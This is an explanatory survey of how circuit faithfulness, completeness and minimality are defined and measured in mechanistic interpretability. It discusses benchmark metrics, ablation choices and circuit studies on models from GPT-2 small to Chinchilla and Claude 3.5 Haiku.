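*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) examines what a search can guarantee about the circuit it returns. It distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" and illustrates them with a six-node network. The nodes compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ (exclusive or) is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six values with ⊕. The repeated terms cancel, so the output equals x₂.

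| Kind of minimal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one node breaks the circuit | nodes 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it | nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | node 1 |

Testing one component at a time can miss a smaller faithful circuit. In a circuit of nodes 1, 2 and 3, for example, removing node 2 or node 3 alone breaks it, but removing both leaves node 1, which is faithful by itself.

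Stronger guarantees of minimality require more tests. In a graph with n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log n tests. Finding a locally minimal one can take about n²/2, because the search must retest the remaining components after each removal. For the edges of GPT-2 small, quasi-minimality takes 15 tests and local minimality up to 528 million.

The search is much easier if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. A single pass through the components then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The six-node network lacks this property, because node 1 alone is faithful but adding node 2 makes the circuit unfaithful.

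Hadad and colleagues proved that a stricter definition of faithfulness can guarantee monotonicity. Under this definition, the circuit must match the network for every input in a continuous region, whatever values the other components take from a region at least as large. Adding a component to the circuit sets that component to its true value, and the circuit already works with that value.

The proof also assumes that any combination of values the components can take separately can occur together. Real networks can easily violate this assumption. For example, two neurons that compute the same function of the input always have equal values.

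Monotonicity also makes it possible to show that no smaller circuit exists. Suppose removing component a breaks the network, and so does removing b and c together. Every faithful circuit must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. Hadad and colleagues collected such breaking sets of up to three components and computed the smallest selection that includes a member of each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this selection. In some runs, the circuit from a single pass was exactly that size, so it was the smallest possible.

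To check faithfulness over a whole region, they joined the network and its circuit into one larger network and gave it to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on outputs. The table compares this certified search with ordinary tests on sampled images. "Robust" is the share of circuits that stayed within the allowed error for every small change to the images. The last column shows how long the certified search took; the sampled search took less than a second.

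| Dataset and unit | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: size | Certified: robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 objects, filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs, filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet runway images, filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

Adding one to three components was enough to make the sampled circuits robust, so they were close to the right size but lacked important components. The guarantee covers only small changes to the chosen images. When the researchers instead certified faithfulness for a range of values in the removed components, the search took up to 5,408 seconds. They tested only vision networks of the kind used in verification competitions, and they acknowledge that current verifiers are limited for state-of-the-art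 models.

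## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

Researchers can't yet prove that a circuit matches a whole language model, so they measure the match on a sample of prompts. They run the circuit with everything outside it ablated and record a metric m, usually the logit difference. They then compare it with the full model and with the "empty circuit", in which they ablate everything. The most common formula, which Mueller and colleagues adopted from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), is

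f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

A circuit that does no better than the empty one has f = 0, and a circuit with the same logit difference as the full model has f = 1.

Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than its logit for "John". The corrupted prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", so the empty circuit has the opposite logit difference, −3.5. If the circuit's difference is 2.1, then f = (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8. If the corrupted prompt used a third name, the empty circuit's difference would be about 0, and a circuit with a difference of 2.1 would have f = 0.6.

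Some papers divide the circuit's score by the full model's without first subtracting a baseline. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) divides the circuit's probability for the right word by the full model's. On that scale, an empty circuit that still gave the right word a 20% chance would score about 0.2 rather than 0.

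### What a faithful circuit can lack

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Besides being faithful, it should be complete, meaning it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal, meaning it contains nothing else. The full model is perfectly faithful and complete, so those two criteria are useful only if the circuit must also be small.

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then check whether both get worse by the same amount. A LessWrong post, *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics 1*, gives the formula. For every set K of components in circuit C,

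incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where M is the full model and F is the average logit difference. GPT-2 small shows why this matters. It has backup name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the output only when the regular name movers are missing. A circuit without the backups can be faithful. But if researchers remove the regular name movers from both, the circuit fails while the full model's backups take over. Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better on this test than a simpler faithful circuit, but it still failed the hardest versions.

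The 26 heads in that circuit have about 67 million subsets, so nobody can test them all. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls completeness computationally intractable. Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit at once, and Arora and colleagues turn the result into a score:

completeness = (m(model without the circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here 0 is best, because it means nothing outside the circuit can do the task. A circuit with only one of the two routes into an OR gate scores 1 on both measures. It is perfectly faithful, but removing it changes nothing. Hanna and colleagues point out that many different circuits can be equally faithful, whereas a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

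Papers use the terms inconsistently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "completeness test" to mean replacing everything outside the explanation, which most circuit papers would call a faithfulness test.

Researchers usually test minimality by removing parts of the circuit, often at random, and checking whether the behaviour changes, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. A backup component can look unnecessary in this test unless the components it backs up are also missing.

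None of these criteria requires that a person can understand the circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a faithful circuit may be too large to understand. *Sparse Feature Circuits* measures interpretability separately, by asking crowdworkers to rate features and neurons.

Faithfulness also doesn't test the explanation of what the parts do. If Wang and colleagues had misunderstood the S-inhibition heads, their circuit would have had the same score. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, does test the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how it replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. For example, if a head only signals which position holds a repeated name, its output from another sentence with a repeated name in the same position should work just as well. The full version treats every path from input to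 output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical.

### Scoring a method at ten circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task, and others wanted every component that affects the result, including those that make it worse. The benchmark therefore has a score for each goal. If k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit, then

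CPR = the area under f, from k = 0 to k = 1

CMD = the area between f and 1, over the same range

A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

The benchmark measures f for circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines. The researchers select edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so a method's CPR and CMD scores usually come from different circuits.

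They also needed a measure of size that works for both nodes and edges. They count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node as the matching fraction of those edges:

size of circuit = the sum, over its edges, of the share of the sending node's dimensions that the circuit keeps

A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so keeping the whole head counts as keeping 409 edges. Keeping 96 of the 768 dimensions of its output counts as an eighth of that, or about 51. A circuit with 1% of the edges can have only 324, so the whole head wouldn't fit. This is probably why circuits made of nodes do badly on the benchmark.

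The largest "circuit" is the full model, so its f is always 1. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained all the edges would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because a straight line joins f = 0 at 50% of edges to f = 1 at 100%. Random edge scores get exactly these values on indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small.

### Why a high CPR need not mean a faithful circuit

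Leaving out components that work against the right answer can raise f above 1. Suppose the helpful components of a model add 5 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. If the empty circuit has a difference of 0, a circuit with only the helpful components has f = 5 / 3.5 = 1.43. This circuit does the task better than the full model, but it leaves out part of what the model does. Wang and colleagues speculate that the harmful heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, help the model hedge and so avoid a large loss when it is wrong.

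This effect can be large. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on indirect-object sentences in Gemma-2 2B, and the circuits that Nikankin and colleagues tested on the benchmark have CPRs from about 1.1 to 5.6. If the average of f is 3.20, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.20, so the EAP-IG circuits are more than three times as far from the model as random ones, which have a CMD of 0.69. The same method has a CMD of 0.04 when edges are selected by absolute score.

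A CPR near 1 doesn't prove faithfulness either, because values of f above and below 1 can cancel out across circuit sizes. The value of f can also be negative, which means the circuit does worse than an empty one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports values as low as −0.85 for GPT-2 circuits with 5% of the edges. CPR is useful for finding components that promote an answer, but CMD is the better measure of whether a circuit behaves like the model.

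### What a low CMD can hide

CMD gives every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so 80% of the weight falls on circuits with between 20% and 100% of the edges. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the total weight. The four smallest circuits, which have up to 1% of the edges, together get only 1.4% of the weight.

Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to 1% and match the model perfectly from 2% on. Its CMD is

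0.009 × 1 + 0.010 × ½ = 0.014

The first term covers the range from 0.1% to 1%, where f is 0, and the second covers the straight line from f = 0 at 1% to f = 1 at 2%. The table lists the results for later starting points, with total edges counted by the common convention.

| f = 0 up to | f = 1 from | CMD | Edges in first faithful circuit, GPT-2 small | Same, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.014 | 650 | 31,858 |
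| 2% | 5% | 0.034 | 1,625 | 79,644 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.074 | 3,249 | 159,288 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.149 | 6,498 | 318,576 |

EAP-IG's CMD on indirect-object sentences is 0.03 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Llama-3.1 8B. Both scores are excellent, but even with a CMD of 0.01, the smallest circuit that matches the Llama model could have more than 10,000 edges. A gap of 0.01 between two methods could come from the small circuits that people hope to read, or from a trivial difference between circuits that keep 50% of the edges. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting f at each size, or the smallest size at which f passes some threshold.

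### The ablation is part of the question

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how much a circuit's score depends on the way researchers ablate everything else. They list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt
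- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

All seven earlier studies they compared had made different combinations of these choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. The original 87% came from ablating nodes at specific token positions by replacing their activations with averages. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower with interchange ablation, which Miller and colleagues call resampling, than with averages. They were also lower when ablating at every token position rather than at specific ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best represents the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

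The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise warns that averages can hide failures on individual inputs.

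The correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a toy transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling leaves this signal unchanged and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation removes the signal, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues' search had seemed to fail with corrupted values because they compared its results with the correct circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared results with the correct circuit for resampling, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

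Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be called best for a set of prompts until researchers also specify the ablation and the metric. Researchers who want to explain why GPT-2 small predicts a name at all should replace activations with zeros, but they should use average activations if they take it for granted that the model predicts a name. How the circuit is defined determines other choices. Researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and if the circuit specifies token positions, they should ablate at those positions.

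### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is the better one when the task and the ablation are fixed. They were concerned that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, which they call context distortion. A head in the circuit then computes something it wouldn't compute in the intact model, and the circuit may get a high faithfulness score because it works well with the replacement signals.

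They used 14 tasks. Four have circuits that researchers had found by hand in ordinary language models: indirect-object sentences, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, so their circuits are known. Each circuit gets two scores:

- F, its faithfulness, is the negative of the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better.
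- Q is the share of answers that match the full model's on 100 other prompts. For greater-than, it is the share of predicted years that are late enough.

Geng and colleagues always measure Q with resampling, but they measure F with resampling, averages or zeros. They compare only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage. They count a pair as misranked if one circuit has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

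They first made circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in a known circuit with others from outside it. They used no search method, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. With resampling, they found misranked pairs on all 14 tasks, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%. With zeros, the rate on the greater-than task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, about what random guessing would give. On two InterpBench tasks it was about 70%, clearly worse than guessing.

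They then ran four search methods 30 times each on every task. One of these, Edge-SP, trains a mask for each edge, much as Edge Pruning does. For the four tasks in ordinary language models, the table gives the share of misranked pairs among circuits found by the same method.

| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
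| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Changing the metric didn't help much. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probability 17.6%.

Many of the pairs misranked with resampling were close to ties, so choosing the wrong circuit usually did little harm. The median loss in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. On three of the four tasks, Q is based on 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each), so 0.67 points is two answers. Misrankings with zeros were more harmful, with losses of at least 5 points in 506 of 2,192 pairs.

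To test whether context distortion was the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss of at least half a point. They restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model, without changing the circuits, and checked whether F now favoured the circuit with the higher original Q. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, from about 80% of the possible groups down to 5%. A selection counted only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They found such a selection for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that were misranked with resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically 17 connections into one component.

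So the ranking often depends on a few signals from outside the circuit. But Geng and colleagues didn't run the same search on correctly ranked pairs as a control, to see how often it would make those rankings wrong. If two circuits have nearly equal scores, many small changes could reverse their order, and 50 attempts give plenty of chances to find one. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may carry information the circuit couldn't compute itself.

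### Does the yardstick escape the same objection?

Q has the same weakness as the score it is supposed to check, because Geng and colleagues measure Q by ablating everything outside the circuit with resampling, which again distorts the inputs to the remaining components. When F also uses resampling, both scores come from the same kind of altered run. The misranked pairs then show that KL divergence and matching answers can disagree, or that two samples of 100 prompts differ, but not which circuit is closer to the intact model's computation.

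For example, suppose the model gives the right name a 90% chance and the wrong one 10% on each of 100 prompts. Circuit A lowers the right name's chance to 60% on every prompt, so its answers all match the model's. Circuit B reproduces the model's probabilities exactly on 97 prompts but gives the right name only 40% on the other three. A scores higher on Q, at 100% to B's 97%, but B has the lower average KL divergence, at 0.02 to A's 0.23. Under Geng and colleagues' definition, F has misranked the pair, but there is a good case that B is the better circuit.

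When F uses zeros and Q uses resampling, a disagreement between them could mean that either is wrong. If Q used zeros, resampling might look unreliable instead. If Miller and colleagues are right that the ablation partly defines the task, the two scores may measure different things.

The comparisons with known circuits are more convincing because they don't depend only on Q. On one of the InterpBench tasks with a 70% rate, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with 30 versions that had 75% of the edges replaced. The known circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99.9% of the time, while the altered versions did so about 11% of the time. F was higher for the altered version in all 30 comparisons with zeros, but higher for the known circuit in all 30 with resampling. Across all 180 altered versions for this task, F put the two circuits in the wrong order 129 times with zeros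 and twice with resampling.

This is strong evidence against using zeros to rank circuits on tasks like this one, but the case against resampling is much weaker. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that Q measures behaviour and that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Still, a small advantage in faithfulness is a poor reason to choose one circuit over another of the same size, particularly if the two metrics disagree.

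### Testing attribution graphs by changing a fact

Attribution graphs match the original model's output by design, so researchers measure faithfulness with the replacement and completeness scores, which measure how much of the graph avoids error nodes. In a September 2026 study, Friedman and Song tested how these scores shift when the model changes but the transcoder doesn't.

Friedman and Song made 20 edits to Gemma-2 2B, one fact at a time, and built graphs before and after each edit with the same transcoder, which had been trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. They attribute the gap between the two scores to the error nodes.

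An example shows how the two scores can differ this much. Suppose a path runs from a token to the output in five steps, with no errors. After an edit, the first feature on the path gets 30% of its input from an error node. Only 70% of the influence on the output now traces back to the token, so the replacement score falls from 1 to 0.7. Completeness is the average over the five steps, four of which still have no error, so it falls only to 0.94. Real graphs have many paths and start with some errors, but a loss at one important step can have the same effect.

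A completeness score can therefore stay high even if the transcoder misses the part of the computation that a researcher wants to explain. The replacement score shows this failure much more clearly. After Friedman and Song edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the replacement score was only 0.49. It didn't recover when they trained the transcoder further on the edited model's activations, using general text from Wikipedia.

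## Does faithfulness hold as models and graphs grow?

Most of the best evidence for faithful circuits comes from simple tasks on GPT-2 small, with graphs of attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers can scale up by using a larger model, a finer graph or a harder task, but many studies change more than one of these at once, which makes it difficult to tell what caused a loss of faithfulness. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues helps because it keeps the type of graph fixed. It tests one task on four models, and five tasks on the largest of them.

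### One task on four models, five tasks on one

The table gives CMD, the circuit's distance from the full model averaged over circuit sizes, where 0 is best. The multiple-choice questions ask for the colour of an object, which the prompt states. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of school science questions with four lettered answers, split into an easy set and a challenge set. EAP-IG here is the version that blends the embeddings of the two prompts.

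| Task | Model | EAP-IG | EAP | Information flow routes | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
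| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

On indirect-object sentences, CMD doesn't get worse as models grow. Llama-3.1 8B has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and 49 times as many edges, yet EAP-IG's CMD is slightly lower on Llama. EAP-IG does worse on Llama with multiple-choice questions. On ARC Challenge, it closes about 70% of the gap between random scores and a perfect match, compared with 99% on indirect-object sentences.

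The CMD of 0.22 on ARC Challenge is too high to come only from small circuits that recover nothing. If every circuit with up to 10% of the edges recovered nothing and every circuit with 20% or more matched the model perfectly, CMD would be only 0.149. So the circuit with 20% of the edges (about 319,000) or the one with 50% (about 796,000) must also differ from the model, unless some smaller circuits did worse than an empty one or overshot the model by more than 100%.

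All three of Llama's weak results involve lettered answers, so the format may make these circuits hard to find. Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama answers 92% of the colour questions correctly but only 71% of the indirect-object prompts, where any word other than the right name counts as an error. The need for scientific knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem either, because the colour questions require none and their CMD is higher than that of ARC Easy. But the colour dataset is small, with 110 training questions and 50 in each test set, and the difference between 0.14 and 0.11 could be noise.

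Model size might matter on these tasks. CMD is higher for Llama than for Gemma on both the colour questions and ARC Easy. But the models come from different companies and differ in more than size, and there is only one at each size.

The ranking of methods also changes. On Llama, plain EAP matches or beats EAP-IG on four of five tasks and trails by 0.01 on the fifth, arithmetic. A second version of EAP-IG, which blends activations at each layer instead of embeddings, does slightly better than the first on indirect-object sentences in Qwen and Gemma but much worse on ARC in Llama, where it gets 0.30 on the easy set and 0.37 on the challenge set. Scoring whole nodes with integrated gradients gives 0.19 on indirect-object sentences in Llama but 0.67 on both ARC sets, which is close to random. Information flow routes do worse than random scores on indirect-object sentences in both Gemma and Llama.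 Good results on GPT-2 small are therefore weak evidence of which method to use on a larger model.

### Which checks are missing on larger models

Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching only on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 because it takes too long on larger models. Uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask for each edge, runs out of memory on those models. Its CMD was 0.03 on indirect-object sentences in both small models and 0.20 on the colour questions in Qwen-2.5.

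Researchers can still measure how faithful a finished Llama circuit is, but they don't know the true effect of each edge. So when EAP-IG's circuit for ARC Challenge isn't faithful enough, they can't tell whether the gradient estimates were wrong or whether any method that scores edges separately would fail.

Exact patching is an imperfect standard even when there is enough compute to run it. Its circuits for Qwen were far less faithful than EAP-IG's, perhaps because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also trained a small model with a known indirect-object circuit and measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others. Exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, while the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81. This result comes from only one model, but it fits the earlier point that the effect of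 patching an edge alone can be a poor guide to its role in a circuit.

The 2025 competition added little about large models. Arad and colleagues' results clearly include Llama scores for only one of the three teams, Nikankin and colleagues. That team's circuits had a CMD of 0.01 on both indirect-object sentences and arithmetic, about the same as EAP-IG's. On the colour questions, their selection method was better than EAP-IG at finding edges that help the right answer (a CPR of 1.22 compared with 1.05) but much worse at reproducing the model.

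The published table also lists a CMD of 0.54 for path search on arithmetic in Llama. That figure is probably in the wrong column, because the team's own paper gives the same figure for the colour questions in Qwen. No team submitted results for Llama on ARC, where better methods would be most useful. Arad and colleagues warn that a blank cell doesn't prove a method is too slow, since a team might have lacked GPUs before the deadline. They also didn't compare running times.

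### The same percentage is a much larger circuit

A circuit with 1% of a model's edges has about 325 edges in GPT-2 small but about 15,900 in Llama-3.1 8B. Even at 0.1%, the smallest size in the benchmark, a circuit can have 1,592 edges in Llama, compared with 32 in GPT-2 small.

This can make the test easier for a larger model. Suppose a task needs 1,000 edges in both GPT-2 small and Llama. That is about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small. If circuits with up to 2% of the edges recover nothing and those with 5% or more match the model, CMD is 0.034. In Llama, 1,000 edges are only 0.06% of the total, so even the smallest circuit can include all of them and CMD can be zero. The actual scores of 0.03 and 0.01 are close to these values. But they fit both a circuit that stays the same size and one that grows considerably, because CMD gives almost no weight to circuits with less than 1% of the edges.

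A different approach is to fix the level of faithfulness and measure how large the circuit must be. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) for Pythia, a family of models that share the same training data and a similar design. They used four simple tasks: indirect-object sentences, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They ran EAP-IG at up to 154 points during training and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while using no more than 5% of its edges.

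Larger models needed circuits with more nodes. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for indirect-object sentences and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. But Pythia has only six models in the range studied, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction about one time in five, though the greater-than result is much stronger evidence. Circuit sizes also fluctuated considerably during training, with no clear pattern.

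The circuit's steps changed less across models than its size did. In Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the indirect-object circuit worked in much the same steps as in GPT-2 small. For the last step, Tigges and colleagues found that removing the heads that copy the right name or suppress the repeated one had more than 70% of the effect of removing every component that could have contributed. The circuits did differ in some ways. For example, only the one in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads.

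This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn about large models by studying small ones. But small models can learn all four tasks, so there may have been few ways to do them. The researchers acknowledge that harder tasks could show different trends. They also left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models out of the circuit search because of the compute required, so the study doesn't cover circuits in models as large as Llama-3.1 8B.

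### A small circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to look for very small circuits in a version of CodeLlama-13B trained to follow instructions. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False and False) or (False and True)". They generated 3,840 expressions for training and 3,070 for testing, each with three to six truth values. They trained one circuit on prompts that gave instructions and another on prompts that gave three worked examples.

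The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

| Circuit | Edges | With instructions | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | nearly 3.9 million | 82.00% / 100% | 89.25% / 100% |
| Trained with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% / 90.00% | 74.50% / 79.00% |
| Trained with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% / 84.50% | 87.25% / 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% / 79.75% | 68.25% / 72.50% |

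Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy in the setting the circuit was trained for. The two circuits share 653 edges, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would usually share none. So the model seems to do the task similarly in both settings, although each circuit loses accuracy in the other setting.

The agreement rates are less impressive than the accuracies. With instructions, the circuit's accuracy is only 2.75 points below the model's, but the two disagree on 10% of the expressions. If both always answer "True" or "False", the circuit gets about 6.4% of expressions wrong that the model gets right, and about 3.6% right that the model gets wrong. These differences partly cancel out when accuracy is computed. Random guessing would agree with the model about half the time.

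Even so, the result shows that a tiny circuit can reproduce most of a fairly large model's answers on a narrow task. Both circuits are so small that a benchmark starting at 0.1% of the edges would miss them. Bhaskar and colleagues analysed only a small part of one circuit and left a full explanation to future work. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

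### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) studied a larger model, the company's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. By the common convention, its graph would have about 40 million edges, but the researchers searched for important heads and MLP blocks rather than edges.

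The researchers chose a task that the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. It reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't match it to a letter. The failure is partly due to training, since a Qwen-2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters later answered all of the benchmark's colour questions correctly.

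Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP block in Chinchilla directly raised the logit of the correct letter, using 128 multiple-choice questions from six topics on which the model does well. Of the 5,200 heads and blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To test these 45, the researchers ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 with their values from a second question that had a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's performance at giving the second question's letter.

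This check is causal, but it is easier than testing whether a circuit can do the task alone. The replacement values came from an intact run, so they already reflected the computation of every earlier part of the model. The test therefore shows that the answer passes through these 45 heads and blocks, but not that they compute it. The researchers describe what such a test finds as a cross-section of the circuit. They also traced some of the earlier steps, including a head in layer 24 that moves information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, but they did not cover how the model knows the answer.

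Explaining the heads was harder than finding them. Some attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of each of these heads to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that the dimensions stood for "first item", "second item" and so on. When they tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The explanation was therefore partly right, but the heads also seem to use something specific to A, B, C and D.

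Uddin and colleagues report using hierarchical clustering to find a circuit in Llama-70B, which is similar in size to Chinchilla, but several figures in their paper are hard to believe. The evidence from Chinchilla is more solid, though it covers one narrow task and is more than three years old.

### More features can make the graph less faithful

Feature graphs can grow even when the model doesn't, because researchers can train a transcoder with more features. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer research model. With more features, reconstruction improved and the replacement model agreed with the original on the next token more often, reaching 50% for the largest version.

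A different test gave a less encouraging result. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed in both the original model and the local replacement model, which includes the error corrections for that prompt. They then made the same small change inside each model and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over the following layers.

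With more features, the direction of these effects became slightly less accurate, and their size became much less accurate after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation divisors fixed. A larger transcoder can match the original model's activations more closely yet respond less like the original to a perturbation. Reconstruction error and next-token agreement don't measure this difference, because both compare the models without perturbing them.

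The researchers also found that features became less general as the transcoder grew. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. With less general features, a person reading the graph has to group more of them by hand, which risks losing information.

Pruning makes a graph readable but less complete. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes, the default setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

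### How well the method worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, three times as many as the largest one for the 18-layer model, but its average reconstruction error was nearly twice as high (21.7% compared with 11.5%). It also used more features per token (235 compared with 88). The additional features didn't make up for Haiku's greater complexity. The 50% agreement on the next token is for the 18-layer model and may overestimate Haiku's, although reconstruction error doesn't determine prediction accuracy.

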